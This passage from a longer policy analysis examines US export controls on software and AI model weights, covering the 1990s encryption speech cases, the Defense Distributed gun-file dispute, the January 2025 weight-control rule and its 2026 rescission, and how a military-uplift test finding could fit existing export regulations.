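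BIS extended the entry in January 2021 and again in January 2022, so it lasted at least three years. It probably met so little resistance because few companies sold anything that fitted its narrow description. The entry is weak evidence that controls on AI software work, both because it was so narrow and because there is no public measure of whether it slowed any foreign military. Cremean describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow and confined to niche, closed-weight products. She thinks agencies have avoided substantial software controls because many such controls would not work.

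BIS could write an entry for a large model faster than it could amend the permanent list, but the wording would be just as hard to get right. A description based on one model's technical features goes out of date quickly, and one based on capability, such as "able to find military vehicles in satellite images", would cover many ordinary programs.

### Gun files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by the activist Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Users downloaded them about 100,000 times within days. The State Department then told the company to take the files down, because they might be technical data under its arms export rules (ITAR) and posting them might be an unlicensed export. The company complied, but other sites already had copies.

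The government was more concerned about terrorists and criminals in countries that restrict guns than about foreign armies, which have better pistols. The case is a weak example of military uplift, but it is a useful test of whether the government can control a file after its release.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the State Department was censoring its speech. A federal court in Texas refused to suspend the restriction during the case, and a divided Fifth Circuit agreed in 2016. The judges thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the harm to the company, in part because nobody could undo publication if the government later won. They did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

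In 2018, under a new administration, the State Department reversed its position, settled the case and agreed to let the company publish. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement's central terms the day before publication was due to resume. In 2019 the judge set those terms aside because the department had not followed the required procedures.

In January 2020 the State and Commerce Departments moved many non-military firearms, along with the related files, from ITAR to the EAR. The EAR normally doesn't cover published material, so posting the files online would have freed them from control. The Commerce Department therefore made an exception. Software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stays under the EAR even after someone posts it on the internet, if it is in an electronic format ready to go into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled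 machine tool. The Seattle judge also blocked these files' move to the EAR, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted his order, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing that kind of decision.

The exception is still in force, and it shows that BIS can control something already public by amending its own regulations. BIS could in principle write a similar exception for model weights. But the existing exception mostly gives the government a way to punish an American who posts a gun file. It has not removed the files from the internet, where people have been copying them since 2013.

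### Whether code is speech

American courts presume that a rule requiring official permission before publishing, known as a "prior restraint", violates the First Amendment. If code is speech, then requiring a licence to post code online looks like a prior restraint. Three cases from the 1990s tested this argument against encryption controls without settling it.

Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had source code printed in the back. The department said he could export the book freely, but it classified a diskette holding the same code as a munition. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech and still ruled for the government. He reasoned that the government was restricting the diskette because it would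 help foreign intelligence targets encode their messages, not because of any idea in it. Such a rule is valid if it serves a substantial interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. Karn objected that the code was already available abroad, but the judge refused to consider this because it was a foreign policy question for the President. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after control of encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, so the ruling has limited weight as precedent.

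As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, which filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also found that the licensing system placed far too few limits on officials, who could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. There was no deadline for deciding applications that reached the President, and rejected applicants could not go to court.

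The majority called its holding narrow. It did not say that all software is expressive, and it took no view on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. It also noted that the government had not argued that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, a danger that might have justified a restraint. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics sometimes used it to explain ideas.

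This opinion has no legal force, though advocates often cite it as having established that code is speech. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government changed its rules first, the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000, and the district court ruled in 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. Only the district court's earlier reasoning that source code is speech remains, and it does not bind other courts.

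The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, was a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption code on his course website. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and the court has not withdrawn that opinion. But it added that national security can outweigh the protection, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. It also said the government would have to prove that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction reduces them in a direct and material way.

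A finding of military uplift could greatly help the government justify a licence requirement. If engineers in a test design better drones with a model than without it, the result is evidence of a real harm. The government would still have to show that the requirement reduces that harm, which is difficult if foreign engineers can download a comparable model.

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that limits on transferring weights target what the weights do, since weights generally express nothing, and that courts have upheld such limits even for source code. Another Lawfare article argues that large language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech because they are models of expressive activity, though it calls the point contestable.

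The first position seems stronger for most closed models. Other cryptographers could read Snuffle's source code, but no one can make sense of a page of weights, so weights are closer to object code. A company that keeps its weights secret also has a weaker free-speech claim than a student who wants to publish. The claim is stronger when a researcher releases weights so that others can check a result.

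Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that policymakers should include First Amendment protections in any system for licensing them without waiting for an answer. The withdrawn Bernstein opinion gives a good idea of these protections, which it took from an earlier Supreme Court case about film censorship. The government would have to decide on a license within a short, fixed time, and a court could promptly review the decision. The government would also have to go to court and prove its case, although judges disagree about whether this duty always applies.

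Current export law falls short of this. The 90-day limit on licence applications still stops running once a case reaches the President, and ECRA exempts BIS from the usual statute under which companies challenge agency decisions. The protections Vagle proposes would give a licensing system a better chance of surviving if the courts later decided that weights are speech, and they would also help companies that have no speech claim. The government would have to act somewhat more slowly, and it might have to defend a secret military assessment before a judge, which Clinton refused to do over foreign availability in 1996. Judges can read classified evidence in private, so the second problem is probably manageable.

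### How far weights resemble the earlier cases

Weights are as easy to copy as the earlier software, so a leak would put the government in the position it was in with PGP in 1991 or the Liberator in 2013. Weights differ from that software in most other respects.

| Item | Size | What a user needs | Who had it when the control began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | From a few pages of source code to several books | A home computer | Governments, companies and academics in many countries |
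| Intrusion tools | Usually small | Unrepaired flaws in the target's software, and often the seller's help | Intelligence agencies, specialist companies and researchers |
| Image-analysis training software | That of an ordinary program | Images, examples and a fairly powerful computer | Probably a small number of specialist companies |
| Gun files | A few megabytes | A 3D printer or a machine tool | Anyone who had downloaded them since 2013 |
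| Closed weights of a leading model | Probably hundreds of gigabytes or more | A server with several advanced AI chips | The developer and perhaps its cloud providers |

The size of a model's weights does little to keep them from leaving a country, beyond giving a company's security team a chance to notice a theft in progress. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It would fill more than 600 million pages if printed as PGP was, so nobody will evade a control on weights by publishing them as a book. But a one-gigabit internet connection could carry the file in a little over two hours.

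Computing power is a bigger difference. Anyone who received PGP could use it at once on a computer they already owned, but running a leading model takes expensive chips, and far more of them to serve a whole army than to answer one engineer's questions. The United States already controls exports of those chips, so chip controls and weight controls can support each other. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious candidate. Chip controls would limit how widely a major military could use a stolen model, but they would not stop it from running the model at all, since it could surely find a few suitable servers.

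The small number of holders may be the most favourable difference between closed model weights and the earlier cases. In the 1990s the mathematics of strong encryption was in textbooks, and programmers in dozens of countries could write their own version. Only a few companies can train a leading model, and those that keep their weights closed have strong commercial reasons to guard them, so a control would mostly require what they already want to do. In this respect they are more like Netscape, which obeyed the encryption rules even though this disadvantaged its foreign customers, than like Zimmermann, Bernstein and Wilson, who all wanted to spread their code as widely as they could. These advantages don't extend to the open-weight models that developers now publish, whose holders are as numerous and scattered as PGP's users were.

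Closed weights also differ from the earlier software because people can use the model without receiving a copy. Netscape had to give foreign customers a copy of its browser to make a sale, so limiting copies limited what those customers could do. A control on closed weights could stop every export of the weights while a foreign military kept using the model through an ordinary account.

The 2015 proposal on intrusion software failed largely because it would have required licences for everyday work among colleagues and between companies. A broad control on weights could meet the same resistance from AI laboratories unless BIS wrote exceptions into it from the start.

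The earlier controls also lasted for different lengths of time, which would matter more to a foreign military than whether they prevented every leak. Limits on key length kept the encryption in most exported software weak for about eight years, even though the knowledge needed to make it stronger was public throughout. Closed weights are easier to contain than that knowledge was, but the advantage they give may not last as long, because rivals can overtake an AI model within a year. The cipher that PGP adopted in 1992 was still strong a decade later.

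## The January 2025 rule on model weights and its rescission

BIS put closed weights on the control list in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The entry was part of the AI diffusion rule, which also dealt with advanced chips. BIS never enforced either part, so nobody knows how well the rule would have worked. It is still the most detailed attempt at a general control on weights, and BIS wrote it without a finding of uplift about any particular model.

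BIS meant the controls on weights and chips to work together, because a foreign military can get a leading model either by obtaining the weights or by training its own, which takes thousands of advanced chips. The chip controls sorted countries into three groups, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could not buy them, and most of the rest of the world faced caps. The standard cap was about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country through 2027. Data-centre companies that BIS had vetted could have more, but BIS set their per-country limits to keep their clusters about a year behind what it expected the most advanced models to need.

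### What the entry covered

The entry, ECCN 4E091, covered a model's "parameters", meaning any values it learned during training. It applied if the developer had used 10²⁶ or more operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) to train the model and had not published the weights. The total included fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task, but not collecting and curating the training data.

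BIS deliberately excluded published weights from the controls. It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". The benefits it listed included safety research by small groups and translation programs by small companies. BIS also stated in the rule that nothing in its security guidelines should prevent a developer from intentionally publishing weights. A developer could therefore have lawfully posted its weights where anyone, including the Chinese army, could download them, but would have needed a licence to send them privately to a bank in Brazil.

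The first of two notes to the entry covered companies that take published weights, train them further and keep the result private. The result stayed outside the control if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If matching the best published model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵. A defence contractor could have adapted an open model to military planning many times over without reaching that limit.

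BIS added the second note to exempt closed models that published ones had overtaken. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free to download. But the note exempted a closed model only if its developer had used fewer operations than it takes to train a model as capable as the best published one, so it could have left some weaker models controlled. Suppose a foreign laboratory found an efficient method and published an excellent model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. An older American model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations might be worse and, on a literal reading, still need a licence.

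### Who needed a licence

BIS gave two reasons for requiring a licence for every destination, even Canada and Britain. Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and anyone who stole weights could copy them and send them anywhere at once. A requirement that covered only China would have done little about a copy that leaked from another country.

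BIS then made exceptions for eighteen places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Some close American partners, such as Poland and Israel, were not among them. BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence for recipients headquartered outside these places and the United States. BIS's accompanying explanation at one point described the presumption as covering every application, but the binding text limited it to these recipients.

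A new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), would have let exporters make most transfers to the favoured group without applying for a licence. It covered companies headquartered in the United States or one of the eighteen places. They could store the weights anywhere except Macau or an arms-embargoed country, provided the site met security conditions. BIS wanted American developers to be able to keep copies abroad, since a model responds faster when it runs near its users.

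BIS's separate rules on military and weapons uses still applied to an American developer with a closed model above the threshold.

| What the developer does with the weights | Result under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Stores them in its own data centre in Japan or Brazil | No licence, if the site meets the security conditions |
| Sends them to a French company's data centre in Brazil | No licence, on the same conditions |
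| Sends them to a Brazilian or Chinese company | Licence needed, and BIS presumes refusal |
| Shows them to a Chinese citizen on its permanent staff in California | No licence |
| Keeps them at home and lets a foreign company use the model through an API | No new restriction |
| Publishes them | No licence |

The fourth row follows from an exemption for deemed exports. BIS did not require licences for the permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the eighteen places. AI laboratories therefore did not have to obtain licences for their own engineers, a problem that had contributed to the failure of the 2015 proposal on hacking tools. But the exemption also meant that the licence requirement did not screen insiders, who are one obvious way for a foreign intelligence service to obtain weights.

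BIS also left API access uncontrolled. It argued that a control on where weights are stored would let customers worldwide keep using even the most advanced models. This made the rule much less burdensome for companies, but it did not stop foreign militaries from using the models through ordinary accounts.

### Security conditions for weights stored abroad

The conditions for using AIA were mainly meant to prevent theft. A leading developer is unlikely to sell its weights to a hostile army, so theft is probably the more realistic danger. The site had to meet the government's "FedRAMP High" standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS also banned windows in the server area and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.

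Staff with unescorted access had to pass vetting. The operator had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. The operator also needed a programme for detecting insider threats. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used.

The most technical condition limited how fast data could leave. The operator had to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send data for its intended use, and cap it at that rate. If someone could still extract all the weights through a connection within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, secured API. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. A busy chatbot service sends out more than that, so its operator would have had to check that the interface could return only answers.

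These precautions are sensible, whatever the merits of the licence requirement, but an export law is an awkward way to secure weights at home. A developer that stored its weights only in the United States needed no licence exception and so did not have to meet the conditions, although a thief who broke into a US data centre would get the same file.

### Models trained abroad or for someone else

BIS also extended the entry to some models that had never been in the United States. It used a "foreign direct product rule", which applies the EAR to some foreign goods made with American technology. BIS treated the chips and servers in a data centre as "major components" of a plant and the weights as the plant's product. If the chips were on the control list and subject to American rules, the weights were also subject to them.

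A French laboratory that trained a large closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips would therefore have needed permission from the US government to send it to a Brazilian customer. Later fine-tuning on other equipment would not have removed this requirement. BIS said it had found that many foreign developers of advanced models used chips made with American technology, so the rule could have covered much of the industry outside the United States.

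Chinese developers would have been harder to control. The rule applied to a Chinese company's closed model if the company had trained it on such chips, but BIS would have had trouble detecting a transfer inside China, let alone stopping it. The entry would also have stopped applying if the company published the weights, as several leading Chinese laboratories do.

For cloud providers, the rule added a warning instead of a new licence requirement. BIS keeps a list of "red flags", circumstances that should make an exporter ask questions before going ahead. The new red flag applied when the American subsidiary of a foreign company, such as an Indian one, rented computing power from an American provider to train a model above the threshold. If the provider hands over the weights inside the United States, they have not left the country, but the subsidiary can send them to its parent the same day.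 BIS told providers to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If it did, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning might have been aiding a violation. A customer could presumably still have exported the weights by lying about its plans.

### The military reasons

BIS based the rule partly on a 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. According to the assessment, AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks, and help governments conduct mass surveillance. BIS also cited its duty under ECRA to restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" and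 so harm American security.

Conventional military uplift played a smaller part in the argument for controlling weights than this suggests. BIS took its account of how foreign forces would use AI from its October 2022 justification for chip controls, where it also said that China could use advanced chips to improve calculations for designing and testing weapons. Its examples of the dangers of stolen weights were a terrorist group with permanent access to a model, instructions for chemical or biological weapons, and software agents that carry out cyberattacks. It mentioned "military end uses" in the same passage but gave no example of one.

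BIS wrote that existing models had "shown concerning capabilities" and that government experts agreed the next generation would make dangerous activities considerably easier. This was a forecast, possibly a good one, about a class of models, most of which did not yet exist, rather than a finding. BIS did not cite a test in which a model had helped soldiers or weapons engineers do anything.

### Counting operations instead of testing

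Because BIS relied on a forecast, it needed some way to tell which models belonged to the next generation. It used the number of operations in training. Developers usually estimate this number with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

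The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two figures together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38% of the threshold. The entry would not have covered this model anyway, because Meta published the weights, but it would not have covered a closed model trained with the same amount of compute either. A closed model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would have been covered, because its total of about 1.02 × 10²⁶ is 2% over the threshold. If its developer had stopped at 16 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10²⁵ and the rule would not have covered the model, though it would have been almost as capable.

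Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token, needs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15.5 trillion tokens, which is 3% of the threshold.

Suppose a company trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of signals and technical reports, so that it can pick out air-defence radars from intercepted signals. Training takes 8.4 × 10²² operations, about 1,200 times fewer than the threshold in 4E091. Even if testers found that the model let an air force locate radars in half the time, 4E091 still would not have covered it. BIS would have had to use some other power, such as an is-informed letter. A closed model above the threshold, however, would have needed a licence even if testers had found that it had no military use.

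A finding of military uplift could have mattered only in the review of license applications. BIS said it would consider a model's performance, along with the destination and the recipient's security, so an official could have cited a worrying test report as a reason to refuse. The entry would still not have covered a small model, even if testing had found uplift.

The case for counting training operations is mostly practical. Developers set a compute budget before training starts, so they can tell months in advance whether they will need a licence. Uplift can't be tested until there is a model, and the weights may already be in a data centre abroad by the time the results are in. Operations are also fairly easy to check from the number of chips and how long they ran. A company can calculate the total itself without seeing secret military scenarios, and the same calculation applies to its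 competitors.

BIS chose 10²⁶ because it thought that controlling the weights of models below that level would achieve nothing, since those weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers could supply similar ones. It called the number "a reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

The number of operations becomes a worse proxy for a model's abilities over time. BIS relied on a consensus that more operations give better performance "given a fixed model architecture", but developers keep changing their architectures and methods. BIS itself said that closed models were ahead of open ones because their developers had found algorithms that got more ability out of the same amount of computing. If two companies can get different abilities from the same number of operations, the number alone is a poor guide to what a model can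 do.

Some sources of ability also add little to the count. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, and the operations used to generate those answers arguably fall under the exclusion for collecting training data. A user can give a finished model more time on a problem, or connect it to maps and simulation software, without further training. Both could matter a great deal to a military planning staff.

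The threshold would have made more sense for choosing which models to test first, since testers cannot examine every model and a very large one is more likely than a small one to be good at many things, including military tasks. As the sole basis for a restriction, it would have restricted some harmless models and missed the specialised ones that a foreign army might want most.

### From January 2025 to November 2026

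The rule's legal history is more complicated than the usual statement that the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and the Federal Register published it two days later. BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and until 15 January 2026 to comply with the data-centre security measures that also governed the storage of weights.

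On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would issue a replacement. The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. At the same time, BIS issued guidance on using advanced chips to train AI models and on keeping chips from being diverted.

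However, a press release cannot repeal a regulation. The department wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in a downloadable version it wrote that it had "initiated" one. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, in November 2025 whether the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress.

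The department told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process and that the diffusion rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. On 26 February, BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule, which it had earlier described as rescinding portions of the diffusion rule and setting up a simpler system. On 13 March, the budget office announced that BIS had withdrawn the final rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

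On 12 May 2026, GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the diffusion rule "remains legally in effect". It also found that the blanket policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule, because it changed the obligations of every company the diffusion rule covered, and that the department therefore had to submit it to Congress. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

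For a year and a half, 4E091 remained a valid entry on the control list, but officials had instructions not to enforce it. A developer that sent closed weights above the threshold to a company in India during that time would have broken the regulations as written, despite a public assurance that BIS would not act on the violation. Pillsbury says this left companies to judge the risk themselves. The instructions were easy to reverse, so a cautious company might have followed the rule anyway. The entry was still on the list when BIS sent its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

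BIS formally ended the January 2025 rule on 19 November 2026 by publishing a new rule that took effect the same day. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents the change as formalising the announcement of May 2025. Morrison Foerster report that the new rule removes most of the old one, including ECCN 4E091 and several licence exceptions. BIS kept two parts of the chip controls: a licence exception for companies that manufacture chips and related equipment, and the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made chips. Without 4E091, the foreign direct product rule for weights and the red flag for cloud providers no longer apply to anything.

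Morrison Foerster lists no new control on weights among the changes. Developers would now presumably treat closed weights as EAR99 unless another entry covers them, though BIS can still restrict them through its other controls or by letter.

### The same concern applied to chips

BIS still expresses concern about foreign militaries in the November rule. It explains that access to enough computing power lets someone train and run models that support military and intelligence work. Its first example is using AI to develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons". BIS therefore refers to conventional weapons more directly than it did when justifying controls on weights in the January 2025 rule, but it now uses the point to justify controls on hardware.

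Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company, but the company could rent the same chips in a third country. The new control on data centres that serve companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country closes this gap. Exporters now need a licence above a limit roughly equal to 760 H100 chips, and Morrison Foerster note that the limit applies to the combined total for linked data centres.

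The control also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that later takes on such customers and passes the limit needs a licence. One that was over the limit before the rule has 90 days from 19 November to get a licence if it wants to continue. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, since it does not think they pose the same threat.

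The limit is low compared with the old threshold for weights. At typical efficiency, 760 H100 chips would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ training operations. The rule can therefore affect companies that only want to run a large model or train a modest one, which the 2025 entry on weights would not have covered.

As in 2025, though, BIS does not need a finding of military uplift. The licence requirement depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it rents, whatever model it runs. A Chinese logistics company and a Chinese missile designer face the same limit, although BIS can treat them differently when they apply for licences. It is unclear how closely the people who test models were involved. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's press release, the Treasury Department and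 the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Chip controls cannot target a single model either. Suppose testers found that one American closed model was far better than its rivals at designing attack drones. If a foreign air force used the model through an account, the model would run on the developer's chips, so the air force would not need to rent any. The November rule would give BIS no way to restrict only that model.

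## What a finding must show, and who would make it

To restrict a single model because of a test result, BIS has to fit the result to an existing legal standard in its regulations or in ECRA. Most of these standards concern who will use an item and for what. Only some give much weight to how much the item helps, which is what uplift testing measures.

A hypothetical finding shows where the gaps are. Suppose CAISI recruits 40 aerospace engineers who have never worked on weapons and splits them into two matched groups. Each engineer must design a guidance system that steers an attack drone to a moving target without satellite navigation. The group with access to an American closed-weight model takes 50 days on average to reach a design that works in simulation, while the group without it takes 100. CAISI concludes that the model halves the time.

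### Military uses and users

The military-use rule looks like the natural place for this finding. BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines military end use to include anything that "supports or contributes to" the development, production, operation or repair of weapons on the US Munitions List. Military end users include armed forces, national police, most government intelligence agencies, and any company whose work supports military end uses.

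Designing guidance for a Chinese attack drone is a military end use because attack drones are on the Munitions List. The definition of military end use sets no minimum contribution, so software that saved the designers an afternoon would meet it, as would a model that saved them 50 days.

The size of the uplift matters more when BIS considers an is-informed letter, because it then has to find an "unacceptable risk" of military use. The regulation doesn't define that phrase. A sensible official would consider both how much a foreign military would gain from the model and how likely that military is to get it. CAISI's finding is good evidence of the gain but doesn't address the likelihood, for which BIS would need something like accounts traced to a Chinese drone maker, or intelligence that a design bureau was trying to obtain the model.

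Without a letter, the rule applies to China only for the items in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*. Most of these are hardware, such as machine tools, bearings and lasers, but a few software entries come close to covering AI models. Entry 7D994 covers software for developing navigation equipment and other avionics. A general-purpose model probably falls outside it, but one the developer fine-tuned to design navigation systems might not. Entry 4D993 mentions software that generates source code automatically, as modern coding models do, but it appears to cover only software specially designed for real-time processing equipment.

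The exporter must also have "knowledge" of the military use. BIS's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* notes that the term covers more than positive knowledge, so a developer cannot escape the rule just by never asking about the use. A finding could matter even if BIS did nothing. Once CAISI had told a developer that its model was good at drone guidance, the developer would find it harder to justify not questioning a customer that makes drones.

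### Military intelligence

The rule on military intelligence covers every item subject to the EAR, so it does not have the gap for unlisted items. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* defines the users as any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. Its examples include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. BIS relied on this rule and on section 4817 of ECRA in its June letter to Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

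The drone finding fits this rule badly because an army would normally assign attack drones to strike units, which are not intelligence organisations. BIS would need evidence that a reconnaissance unit would use the model, or that the drones would support such a unit's work. A finding that a model can locate people from fragmentary information would fit much better, because military intelligence organisations do that work themselves.

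If the user is a military-intelligence organisation, though, its purpose in using the model doesn't matter. The GRU would be a prohibited customer even if it used the model only for payroll. As with the military-use rule, uplift helps BIS show that a risk is unacceptable, but it is not part of the definition.

### Drones, missiles and weapons of mass destruction

The regulations come closest to a test of uplift in their rules on missiles and drones. *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a licence for any item that the exporter knows will help design, build or operate drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres in certain countries, including China. It also covers drones of any range that will deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, almost anywhere in the world.

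CAISI's finding doesn't specify the drone's range. Software that finds a moving target in the last few kilometres of flight could steer a drone that flies 150 kilometres or one that flies 600. To send a letter under this rule, BIS would need to show an unacceptable risk that the model would be used in longer-range drones, or in drones for weapons of mass destruction. Testers could help by specifying a long-range drone in the task. An exporter, by contrast, must apply for a licence if it knows that a customer in one of these countries will use the item for drones but cannot find out their range.

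BIS must refuse an application if it finds that the export would make a "material contribution" to the spread of such weapons. It weighs factors including how significant the export's contribution to the design would be and what the recipient country's own drones can already do. Together, these two factors come close to the definition of military uplift.

The 50 days that CAISI's engineers saved would therefore count for a lot, but those engineers had never worked on weapons, and a more experienced team might save less time. A Chinese bureau that has built drones for years might need 45 days without the model and 40 with it, an uplift of five days. CAISI could deal with this by adding a group of experienced weapons engineers, or by asking intelligence agencies to estimate how good the foreign bureau is.

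BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* sets the same "material contribution" standard for chemical and biological weapons and applies worldwide. eCFR's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* covers items the exporter knows will be used "directly or indirectly" in nuclear explosive work and certain other nuclear activities, except in 22 countries such as Canada, Japan and Turkey. The drone finding would not justify a control under either rule. BIS would need evidence that the model helps a user make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, for example by correcting mistakes in the production of a nerve agent.

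### Emerging technologies

Section 4817 of ECRA, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, sets the strictest formal standard. The President leads a process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy and State identify emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and are not already on certain other lists. The departments can use public and classified information, and must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. The process must include a period for public comment.

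A CAISI report could be one source for this process. Halving the design time shows that the model has military value, but a tool that speeds up one task in one type of weapon may not be "essential". Officials would have a better case if it also gave similar help with radar, logistics and targeting.

CAISI would need another experiment to account for foreign development. It could give a third group of engineers the best model that a foreign army can already download. If they need 60 days, the American model saves ten days compared with what is available, and a control could protect only those ten days rather than the 50 days in the original finding.

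It is unclear whether BIS can act before the agencies finish this process. The section lets Commerce impose "interim controls", including by telling a single person that it needs a licence, but only on technology "identified pursuant to" the process, which includes the comment period. Read literally, this means BIS has to wait. The opposite reading is that BIS can act sooner, because an interim control makes sense only if BIS can use it before the process ends. In June, four members of the House asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the process for Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

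The full process could easily take longer than a model stays at the frontier. Nearly three years after Congress passed ECRA, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises Congress, reported that Commerce had failed to meet its responsibilities under the act and criticised a years-long delay in defining emerging and foundational technologies.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce must at least require a licence to export it to countries under a US embargo, including countries under an arms embargo, such as China. Commerce may require a licence, but does not have to, when a company sells a "finished item" that it generally makes available to customers. A commercial AI model may well fit that description. The State Department must also propose the control to the relevant international export control groups. If they have not adopted it within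 three years, the government may decide whether to keep it as a purely American control.

The legal tests also differ in where they apply and in how BIS decides applications.

| Legal test | Where it applies | Licence decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Military use or user | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela, and their listed military users elsewhere | BIS presumes refusal; for Russia and Belarus it generally refuses, with room for some food and medicine |
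| Military intelligence | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea | BIS presumes refusal |
| Long-range rockets and drones | A group of countries that raise concerns about missiles, including China | BIS refuses if the export would make a material contribution |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Worldwide | BIS refuses if the export would make a material contribution |
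| Emerging technologies | At least the countries under a US embargo | Departments review each case, and Commerce must consider threat information from the Director of National Intelligence |

### How much help is too much

None of these provisions gives a number for how much a model may help. The 300-kilometre limit is a published government threshold that covers conventional weapons, but it applies to a weapon's range, not to the help a model gives. The January 2025 rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations applied to models regardless of the danger they posed, so it covered conventional weapons without singling them out.

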